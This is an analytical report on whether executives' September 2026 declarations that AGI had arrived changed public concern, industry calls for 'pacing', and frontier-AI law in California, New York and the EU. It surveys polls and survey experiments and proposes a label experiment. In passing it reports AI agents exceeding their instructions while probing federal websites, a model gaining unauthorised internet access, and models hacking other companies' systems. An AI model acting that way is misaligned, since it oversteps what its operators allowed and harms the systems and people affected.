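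The organisers chose their words carefully, calling for "pacing" rather than a pause or a shutdown. Zvi thinks this allowed people to sign who would have rejected anything stronger. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls "pacing" the "more anodyne term". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger. The mild word may therefore have gained signatures but made the statement sound less urgent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

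OpenAI had already disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The main reasons it gave were the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason the speaker or company gave |
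|---|---|---|
| March | Huang declares AGI | AI could create a $1 billion company |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause | AI might soon build its own successors |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Companies might be close to automating AI research |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause | The July incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| 3 September | Brockman declares an "AGI era" | Astra's abilities, especially its use of computers |
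| 6 September | Huang declares AGI again | Astra |
| 6 September | Pachocki calls for slowdowns | Weak alignment and monitoring, and self-improving AI |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins another pause | A research model had gained limited internet access |

The September declarations cannot have caused anything in the first four rows. Huang's March declaration could have, but there is little sign that it did. In July, Axios traced the growing demand for government intervention to Anthropic's April disclosure that a model had taught itself to find and exploit hidden security flaws, the company's call in June, and the July incident. It did not list Huang's podcast appearance. One news story is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the record.

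### What followed

The day after Brockman's briefing, New York legislators wrote to the AI companies, asking them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it (New York State Assembly, 2026). The legislators said they were responding to the speed of developments, which they expected to outpace government. They probably started drafting the letter before Astra came out, although they could have written a joint letter like this in a day.

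On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Like Pachocki, they were worried about what the companies would build next, so doubting that Astra was AGI would not have been a reason to dismiss their warnings. Pachocki's argument was also the one that spread. OpenAI cited his call for extreme caution later that month in its policy proposals, which included common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

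The US government drew the opposite conclusion. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned. He argued that China would not pause, and that if it pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Later in September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump considered fears about AI overblown. The more powerful people believe AI to be, the stronger Bessent's argument becomes. Someone who accepted it and then came to believe that AGI had arrived might well feel more urgency about winning the race with China, rather than about safety or regulation.

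OpenAI's second pause followed less than three weeks after the declarations. OpenAI later said that it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and began because a research model had gained limited internet access. Condon, reporting on 26 September, linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The two accounts differ on the trigger, but in both it was something that AI systems had done, so OpenAI would have had the same reason to pause if Brockman had never mentioned AGI.

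People inside the industry did not need the label to be alarmed. It did not visibly calm them either, since the calls for restraint continued after Huang announced that AGI had arrived. This does not prove that the label had no effect. Coxon or the legislators might have felt more urgency after hearing it, and would have had little reason to mention it.

It shows even less about the public. Researchers and officials could read the technical evidence on Astra, but many other people may have heard little beyond "AGI has arrived". Some may have become less worried and others more, which could leave average concern unchanged. A poll taken before and after 3 September could not have separated the effect of the label from the effects of Astra itself or of Pachocki's and Coxon's warnings.

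Isolating the label's effect would require comparing people who learned about Astra as "AGI" with people who learned about it without that label. The closest available comparison is with August, when OpenAI was already warning that Astra might be a critical cybersecurity risk but neither Brockman nor Huang had yet called it AGI. OpenAI's precautions at that point clearly did not depend on the label. But few people outside the company could use Astra in August, so the release itself could explain any change in public worry in September.

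## What survey experiments show about labels, timelines and concern

In September 2026, people heard the AGI label together with news of Astra and insiders' warnings, but a survey experiment can isolate the label's effect. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, give the groups texts that differ in only one respect, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are alike on average, a large difference in their answers can be attributed to the difference between the texts.

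No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some participants to be told that AGI already exists. The closest experiments vary the date of a forecast, the wording of a description, the kind of danger in a headline, or whether participants use AI. Perceived urgency depends on how likely, bad and near people believe a danger is, and on whether they think action would help. Each experiment tests some of these beliefs.

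### Nearer and later forecasts

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to test whether people worry more when job losses from AI are forecast to come sooner. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Everyone then answered questions about job loss and about three policies: a universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining.

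UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more worried but had no effect on the policies they wanted. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group, whereas the 2026 group should have been the most worried if nearness drives urgency.

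Menon and Zhang's explanation is that people found the nearer dates less credible. In March 2024, a forecast of mass job losses by 2026 was less than three years away, and a reader who thought this absurd might have dismissed the rest of the text too. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* supports this explanation, since it reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change respondents' estimates of when job losses would happen. The experiment therefore shows that telling people a danger is near may not convince them, but it shows much less about how they react once they believe it.

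Chance could also explain why only the 2060 group stood out. With equal groups of 610 and a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. If the 2060 forecast raised worry by 7 points and the 2026 forecast raised it by 4, only the 2060 result would be statistically significant, but the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Combining the three forecast groups reduces the margin to about 4.6 points, which may be why Menon and Zhang found an effect on worry when they pooled them.

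The credibility explanation matters for declarations that AGI is already here, because they put the date nearer than any forecast can, and a listener who finds them unbelievable may ignore them. But people in September 2026 had seen far more capable models than Menon and Zhang's respondents had, and could have found such a declaration easier to believe.

The study was also about jobs, and none of the three policies was a safety measure such as testing models before release. A person may doubt that employers will replace millions of workers with AI within two years and still believe that criminals could use a new model next week. The null result is therefore only a reason not to assume that short timelines produce support for regulation. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a discussion of American public opinion, makes that assumption when it advises policymakers to expect more support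 for AI legislation if people think AGI will arrive within five years.

Earlier experiments on automation also found that warnings did not reliably change policy preferences. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a series of studies in which Zhang told people about the risk of automation, which changed their factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, the effect depended on which policy people were asked about. Information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

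### Human-like language and a "doomsday" text

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a label by changing the words about AI while keeping the facts the same. Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities to machines. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read matching texts about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy.

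Hou and colleagues recruited US residents between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers, and answered again. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, and whether testing could make it safe. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on AI's competence compared with teachers. The results for language models alone were less clear because the groups were smaller. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes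 and was inconclusive on others, including loss of control.

A fifth group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three articles about severe risks. One passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action "with the clock ticking". Afterwards, participants had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they stayed the same. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Opinions therefore very probably changed, but these figures don't measure by how much, because a small shift that nearly everyone shares can produce a huge Bayes factor.

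The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's beliefs about losing control of AI, and it favoured little or no change in their beliefs about AI replacing human work.

The doomsday result is also less secure than the comparison of wordings. The researchers compared the same people's answers before and after reading, with no control group that read something neutral. They asked different questions about safety testing the second time, in a fixed order, so the questions themselves could account for some of the apparent loss of confidence. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is more reliable. Even so, people who have just read three alarming articles may guess what answers the researchers expect.

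Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to the information in a text than to its style. If so, for people who already know what a model can do, the AGI label should have as little effect as the word "think" did. It should have more effect on people who learn something about the model from the label.

The experiment's questions about losing control measured how likely people thought the danger was, those about society measured how severe they thought it would be, and those about testing measured whether they thought precautions work. It did not measure how near they thought the danger was. The drop in confidence in testing matters because a warning can make people both more afraid and less hopeful. Some would then give up on precautions, while others would decide that testing was inadequate and ask for stricter measures.

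### Warnings about catastrophe and concern about present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The same objection applies to declaring that AGI has arrived, if doing so makes people think about superintelligence instead of the systems in use today.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the "distraction hypothesis", the idea that warnings about AI catastrophes draw attention away from its immediate harms, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that the catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophes without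 reducing concern about immediate harms. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophes.

This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds. Concern about present harms started high and could have fallen a long way, so a strong distracting effect should have been visible in a sample of this size. But people can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can deal with both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, makes this point about the study and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

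Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which combines how likely and how bad people think a danger is. They did not vary when the catastrophe would happen, and their headlines did not declare that AGI had arrived. Their result suggests that a declaration could make people more afraid of future systems without reducing their worries about current ones. It is less informative about whether a calming declaration would lower fear of catastrophe without affecting concern about bias or jobs.

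### Why concern may not become urgency

Americans can think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct and still give it a low priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (a quarter of all voters polled) did not name AI.

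These voters already believed that extinction was likely, but they may not have believed that it was near or that a politician could prevent it. Some may also have answered without much thought. The poll cannot distinguish these explanations, but it shows why a study of AGI declarations should measure more than how afraid people are.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI might get people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. The researchers work for advocacy organisations and a campaigning agency and wanted to find persuasive messages, so their results concern mobilisation rather than how dangerous AI is. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and respond more to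 harms they can connect with their own lives. If so, telling people that superintelligence is now closer could frighten them without making them call their representatives.

Perceived risk goes together with support for safety rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two choices were about a quarter as large.

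People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, not people's beliefs about risk. People who worry about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so making somebody more worried might not make them want stricter rules. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, for example, worry rose without any change in policy preferences.

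Reassuring messages about AI, on the other hand, have changed people's views on policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

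Only an experiment that used both reassurance and warnings about the same system could show whether reassurance works better. These studies covered different subjects and policies, and people may care less about their views on AI's electricity use than about their views on catastrophe. Reassurance may also seem to work better because support for regulation is already so high. If 86% of people favour a rule, a warning can add at most 14 percentage points, while reassurance has much more room to reduce support.

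### Getting used to AI

Familiarity may make AGI less frightening if it turns out to be a chatbot that people already use. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Britain in July 2023, when Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts. All of them improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing texts, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

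Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit them or do more good than harm, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Using ChatGPT did not make them more afraid of losing their jobs, either to a machine or to someone better with technology.

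Changes among women and men went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. In the control group, 13% of women and 8% of men feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills. Among those who used ChatGPT, 7% of women and 10% of men did. Reactions to the AGI label might cancel out in the same way.

People who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government retraining programmes, even though they were no more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit personally but thought others might suffer. Familiarity therefore reduced support for limits on AI but increased support for government help with its consequences.

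The experiment measured two aspects of perceived urgency, namely how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs and how seriously they took AI as a threat. It did not measure when they expected the danger to come or whether they thought regulation would work. It also did not test whether people get used to AI over months or years, because participants answered the questions right after using the tool and the median participant finished in 28 minutes. Many were still novices, since 23% never used ChatGPT despite having an account. ChatGPT in 2023 was useful but could do little on its own, so half an hour with a system that controls a computer and works unsupervised might leave people more alarmed.

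Over longer periods, Americans have used AI more without becoming less worried about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found chatbot use well above its 2024 level, but more people expected AI's effects on them and on society to be negative than positive. A month later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that use was increasing while views of AI became more negative.

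The change among young adults is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry less about AI as they become familiar with it. Gallup (2026) found that 75% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 62% a year earlier. Among all adults, the figure rose from 73% to 79%.

These trends are consistent with the British experiment. Using AI could make each person slightly less worried while layoffs, incidents and warnings made everybody more worried, and concern would still rise overall. But the trends do show that any calming effect of familiarity has been too weak to offset everything else. If calling AI "AGI" helps to normalise it, that effect might not show up in polls either.

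### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls taken around the September declarations do not consistently show a change. The most useful comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked about the same thing before and after the declarations. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March.

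Other polls suggested that alarm was growing. On 22 September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported record anxiety. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a survey from 18 to 21 September. Both reports could be consistent with Quinnipiac's results, because people's expectations about daily life may stay the same while they become more afraid of a catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

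Whether people think AI is developing too fast seems closer to perceived urgency. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, so at first sight opinion had not changed.

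But the two polls offered different answer options. Pew let people choose "not sure", and 16% did, while AP-NORC's published results have no such category. Among people who gave a definite opinion, 75% in the Pew poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The polls can therefore suggest either no change or a ten-point fall, depending on whether one counts the people who were unsure. Small changes in wording matter too. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" on one question, but the figure was closer to 65% on a similar question about three weeks later, assuming the sample had roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

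A stable average can also hide movement in opposite directions. In the later of those two YouGov polls, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Differences between the pollsters' methods may account for some of the increase. But the wider gap would also fit with Democrats having become more worried over the summer and Republicans less, leaving the total almost the same.

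If the parties did move apart, President Trump's opposition to slowing AI is a more obvious explanation than a remark by Brockman or Huang. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions his opposition alongside AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and midterm campaign arguments about data centres. Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its results. All of these were in the news within weeks of the declarations, and any of them could have changed people's answers.

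Even daily polls could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of Astra itself, because both arrived on the same day. Pollsters could compare people who had heard the declaration with those who had not, but people who follow AI news closely would also have heard the warnings, and may already have been more worried.

The polls are better evidence about how much support regulation already had. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that about three-quarters of 2,000 US adults wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, but polls by organisations that don't had similar results. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent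 safety standards even if they slowed development. When asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The AGI label may therefore affect how much people prioritise regulation more than whether they support it.

### An experiment on the label itself

A direct test would describe the same system to everyone and vary only the label. All participants might read that a new model can finish a day's worth of a skilled programmer's work and solve unfamiliar puzzles, but still needs supervision on long projects. Half would then read that the president of the company that built it calls it "artificial general intelligence, or AGI", and the other half that he calls it "our most capable model yet". Both groups need a quotation from the same person, because otherwise the experiment would mix the effect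 of the label with that of an executive's endorsement.

The researchers should cross this difference with three kinds of message. A reassuring message would point out that daily life has continued as normal and that the worst dangers belong to later systems. A warning would argue that less time now remains to prepare for those systems. The remaining participants would read neither. This gives six versions of the text:

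| | No further message | Reassurance | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AGI label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| With the AGI label | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |

The additional messages matter because the label could have opposite effects in different settings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people who read version 1 want the government to act within a year, and that the label makes no difference on its own. The label raises that figure from 65% to 70% when it appears with the warning, and lowers it from 55% to 50% when it appears with the reassurance. The label's average effect across all six versions is then zero, even though it strengthened both messages.

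Participants would then answer a separate question about each part of urgency: how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be, when it might happen, and how much new rules could reduce it. An older survey of Americans shows why these questions should be separate. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, close to the 49% they gave weapons of mass destruction. But they expected the weapons to have a much greater impact, scoring them 3.04 on average against 2.29 for AI. A single question about "concern" could have missed that difference. The same survey included an experiment on what people take the words "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" to cover, so studying labels in this field has a precedent.

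An open-ended question would also help, since asking directly about extinction from AI suggests the idea to people. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI.

The policy questions should name particular measures, such as compulsory testing before release, a coordinated slowdown, a ban on superintelligence and retraining for workers. Participants should also rank AI against other issues, because almost everyone may support testing while few think it urgent. A week before the experiment, the researchers could ask participants what they think AGI means, so that the text doesn't influence their definitions. They could then check whether those who equate AGI with superintelligence react differently.

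The sample would have to be large. The estimates below assume yes-or-no questions with answers split about evenly, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

| Effect the researchers want to detect | People per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes answers by 5 points on average across all messages | About 520 | About 3,100 |
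| The label adds 5 points with a warning and subtracts 5 with reassurance | About 785 | About 4,700 |
| The label changes answers by 5 points within each kind of message, tested separately | About 1,570 | About 9,400 |

Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than any of these totals, so the experiment is feasible. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

By late 2026 many participants will already have heard the claim that AGI has arrived, so reading it again may not affect them. Researchers could ask about this in the earlier survey and recruit enough people who hadn't heard the claim, though such people probably follow the news less than average. Surveying everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasted, but it wouldn't reproduce the experience of hearing companies call their products AGI every week for years. Hou and colleagues think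 the effects of language on opinion could build up through that kind of repeated exposure.

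## How the word AGI enters laws and policy debate

Declaring that an AI system is AGI barely changes what the law requires of its developer in California, New York or the European Union, because the rules for the most capable models depend mainly on how much computing power went into training and how much money the developer makes. The declaration might still change which laws legislators are willing to pass, since supporters and opponents of a bill can both use the word in their arguments. In 2026, however, most politicians and executives gave other reasons for supporting or opposing legislation.

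### What triggers duties in California, New York and the EU

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which are broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

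SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model could do any of these things without being generally intelligent.

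New York adopted the same two thresholds and most of the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state before it can develop or operate a frontier model there. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

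The EU's AI Act comes closer to the idea of AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (Springlex, *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*). That is not far from what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant by AGI in 2023. But generality by itself brings only the Act's basic duties for such models. The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*). In deciding this, the Commission has to consider factors such as the model's size, its training data and the computing power used (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria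 for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*).

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out that the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks the provider finds. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the capability condition. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

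### One model under three laws

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model in California, New York and the EU after the New York law has taken effect. It used 8 × 10^25 operations to train the model, and its revenue last year was $400 million. The training computation is below the American threshold but eight times the amount that triggers the European presumption. The table covers three later events for the same model.

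| Event | Duties in California and New York | Duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model | None as a frontier developer | Systemic-risk duties |
| It declares the model AGI | No change | No change |
| It trains the model further, using another 4 × 10^25 operations | Model information and incident reports | No change |
| Its annual revenue rises to $600 million | From the next year, a risk plan, risk summaries and, in New York, a disclosure statement | No change |

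Further training matters because both states add it to the original run, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Declaring the model AGI changes nothing in either column. If the company later withdrew the declaration and said the model had never been AGI, it would still have all the same duties.

A declaration could still matter indirectly. If it attracted enough customers to push revenue over $500 million, the company would become a large developer the following year. It could also weaken the company's case in Brussels, since a provider that had advertised its model as AGI would find it awkward to argue that the same model was exceptionally harmless. Both American laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The statement "We have built AGI" is probably too vague to violate them. Adding that the model could not help anyone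 attack a power grid might be a violation if the company's own tests showed otherwise, although the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed. If a company trained a very capable model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the model could fall below the state's threshold even if everyone agreed that it was AGI. The EU is better prepared for this, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much computing power its training used. *Recital 111*, which explains the EU's threshold, says that capability benchmarks should supplement it.

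From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on AGI would do badly on all three criteria. A developer cannot know before training whether people will call the model AGI, and outsiders who examine the finished model still disagree. Microsoft and OpenAI had similar trouble with their AGI clause before they replaced it with dates and a cap on payments.

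### The American defence act that names AGI

One federal law, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, does use the term. The act, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-in-command of each military service. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) contains the provision, which requires the committee to prepare a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against its use.

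The act doesn't define AGI, but an earlier version did. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a very similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which called the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". By the time Congress passed the provision, the committee's name no longer included AGI, and most of its tasks covered advanced AI more broadly, with AGI as one example.

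That made the provision depend less on whether anyone declares that AGI has arrived. Under the Rounds bill, officials who accepted that Astra was AGI might have asked why they were still studying the technologies that would "support achievement" of it. The enacted text leaves the committee plenty to do without requiring anyone to decide whether Astra is AGI. If "existing" refers to the models of December 2025, when the act became law, the committee should plan for Astra, which is more advanced than they were. If it refers to the models that exist when the committee meets, the committee should plan for Astra's successors.

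The provision also puts no duties on AI companies, including OpenAI. The committee reports to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends in December 2027. Its report could have some political effect, because most of it is likely to be public. A statement by the Pentagon's leaders that AGI existed would also carry more weight than a post by Jensen Huang.

News coverage restored the emphasis on AGI that Congress had removed. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) put the term in its headline and used IBM's definition, which requires a system to match people at "any task". That is a much higher standard than the "most cognitive tasks" in the Rounds bill. A reader could easily have concluded that Congress was preparing for something more powerful and more clearly defined than the law describes.

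### The reasons executives and legislators gave

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agreed on most of the diagnosis. All three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and a single US-led body that could set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. They differed over how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted an agency that could block releases, like the US aviation regulator.

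All three plans cited near-term threats to national security, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. Governments can test models for the specific capabilities behind these threats. Hassabis also wanted safeguards in place before AGI arrived, but his case for testing whether models help people make weapons does not depend on the forecast that AGI is coming.

Specific capabilities had already changed minds in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. The change was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Bullock does not trace the shift to Huang's podcast declaration in March.

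OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into other companies' systems prompted the next proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it days later, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, adds that the government could order a shutdown or restrict a risky model.

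The first version of the FRONTIER Act came out on the same day. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said AI was "advancing rapidly" and that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill proposed independent audits and incident reports, with stricter requirements for larger developers. Obernolte also wanted the United States to remain the leader in AI, an aim that opponents of regulation often cite.

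### Congress after the September declarations

Any direct political effect of the declarations by Brockman and Huang should have been easiest to see in the two weeks that followed. Congress was agitated about AI at the time. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But no legislator appears to have cited either declaration as a reason for or against regulation.

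A week after Huang's post, Senator Adam Schiff of California asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". "Hurtle towards" implies that AGI has not arrived, so Schiff was using it as a deadline, much as Hassabis had in July. He either did not know that two executives had just announced its arrival or did not believe them. His detailed reasons, none of which depended on mentioning AGI, were the warnings from experts and executives, developers' loss of control over "rogue" AI agents, and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media.

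Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Calling Astra AGI would not bring it under the ban. The label might help Sanders win votes if other senators took it as a sign that superintelligence was close, or lose him votes if they decided that these milestones were less dramatic than people had claimed.

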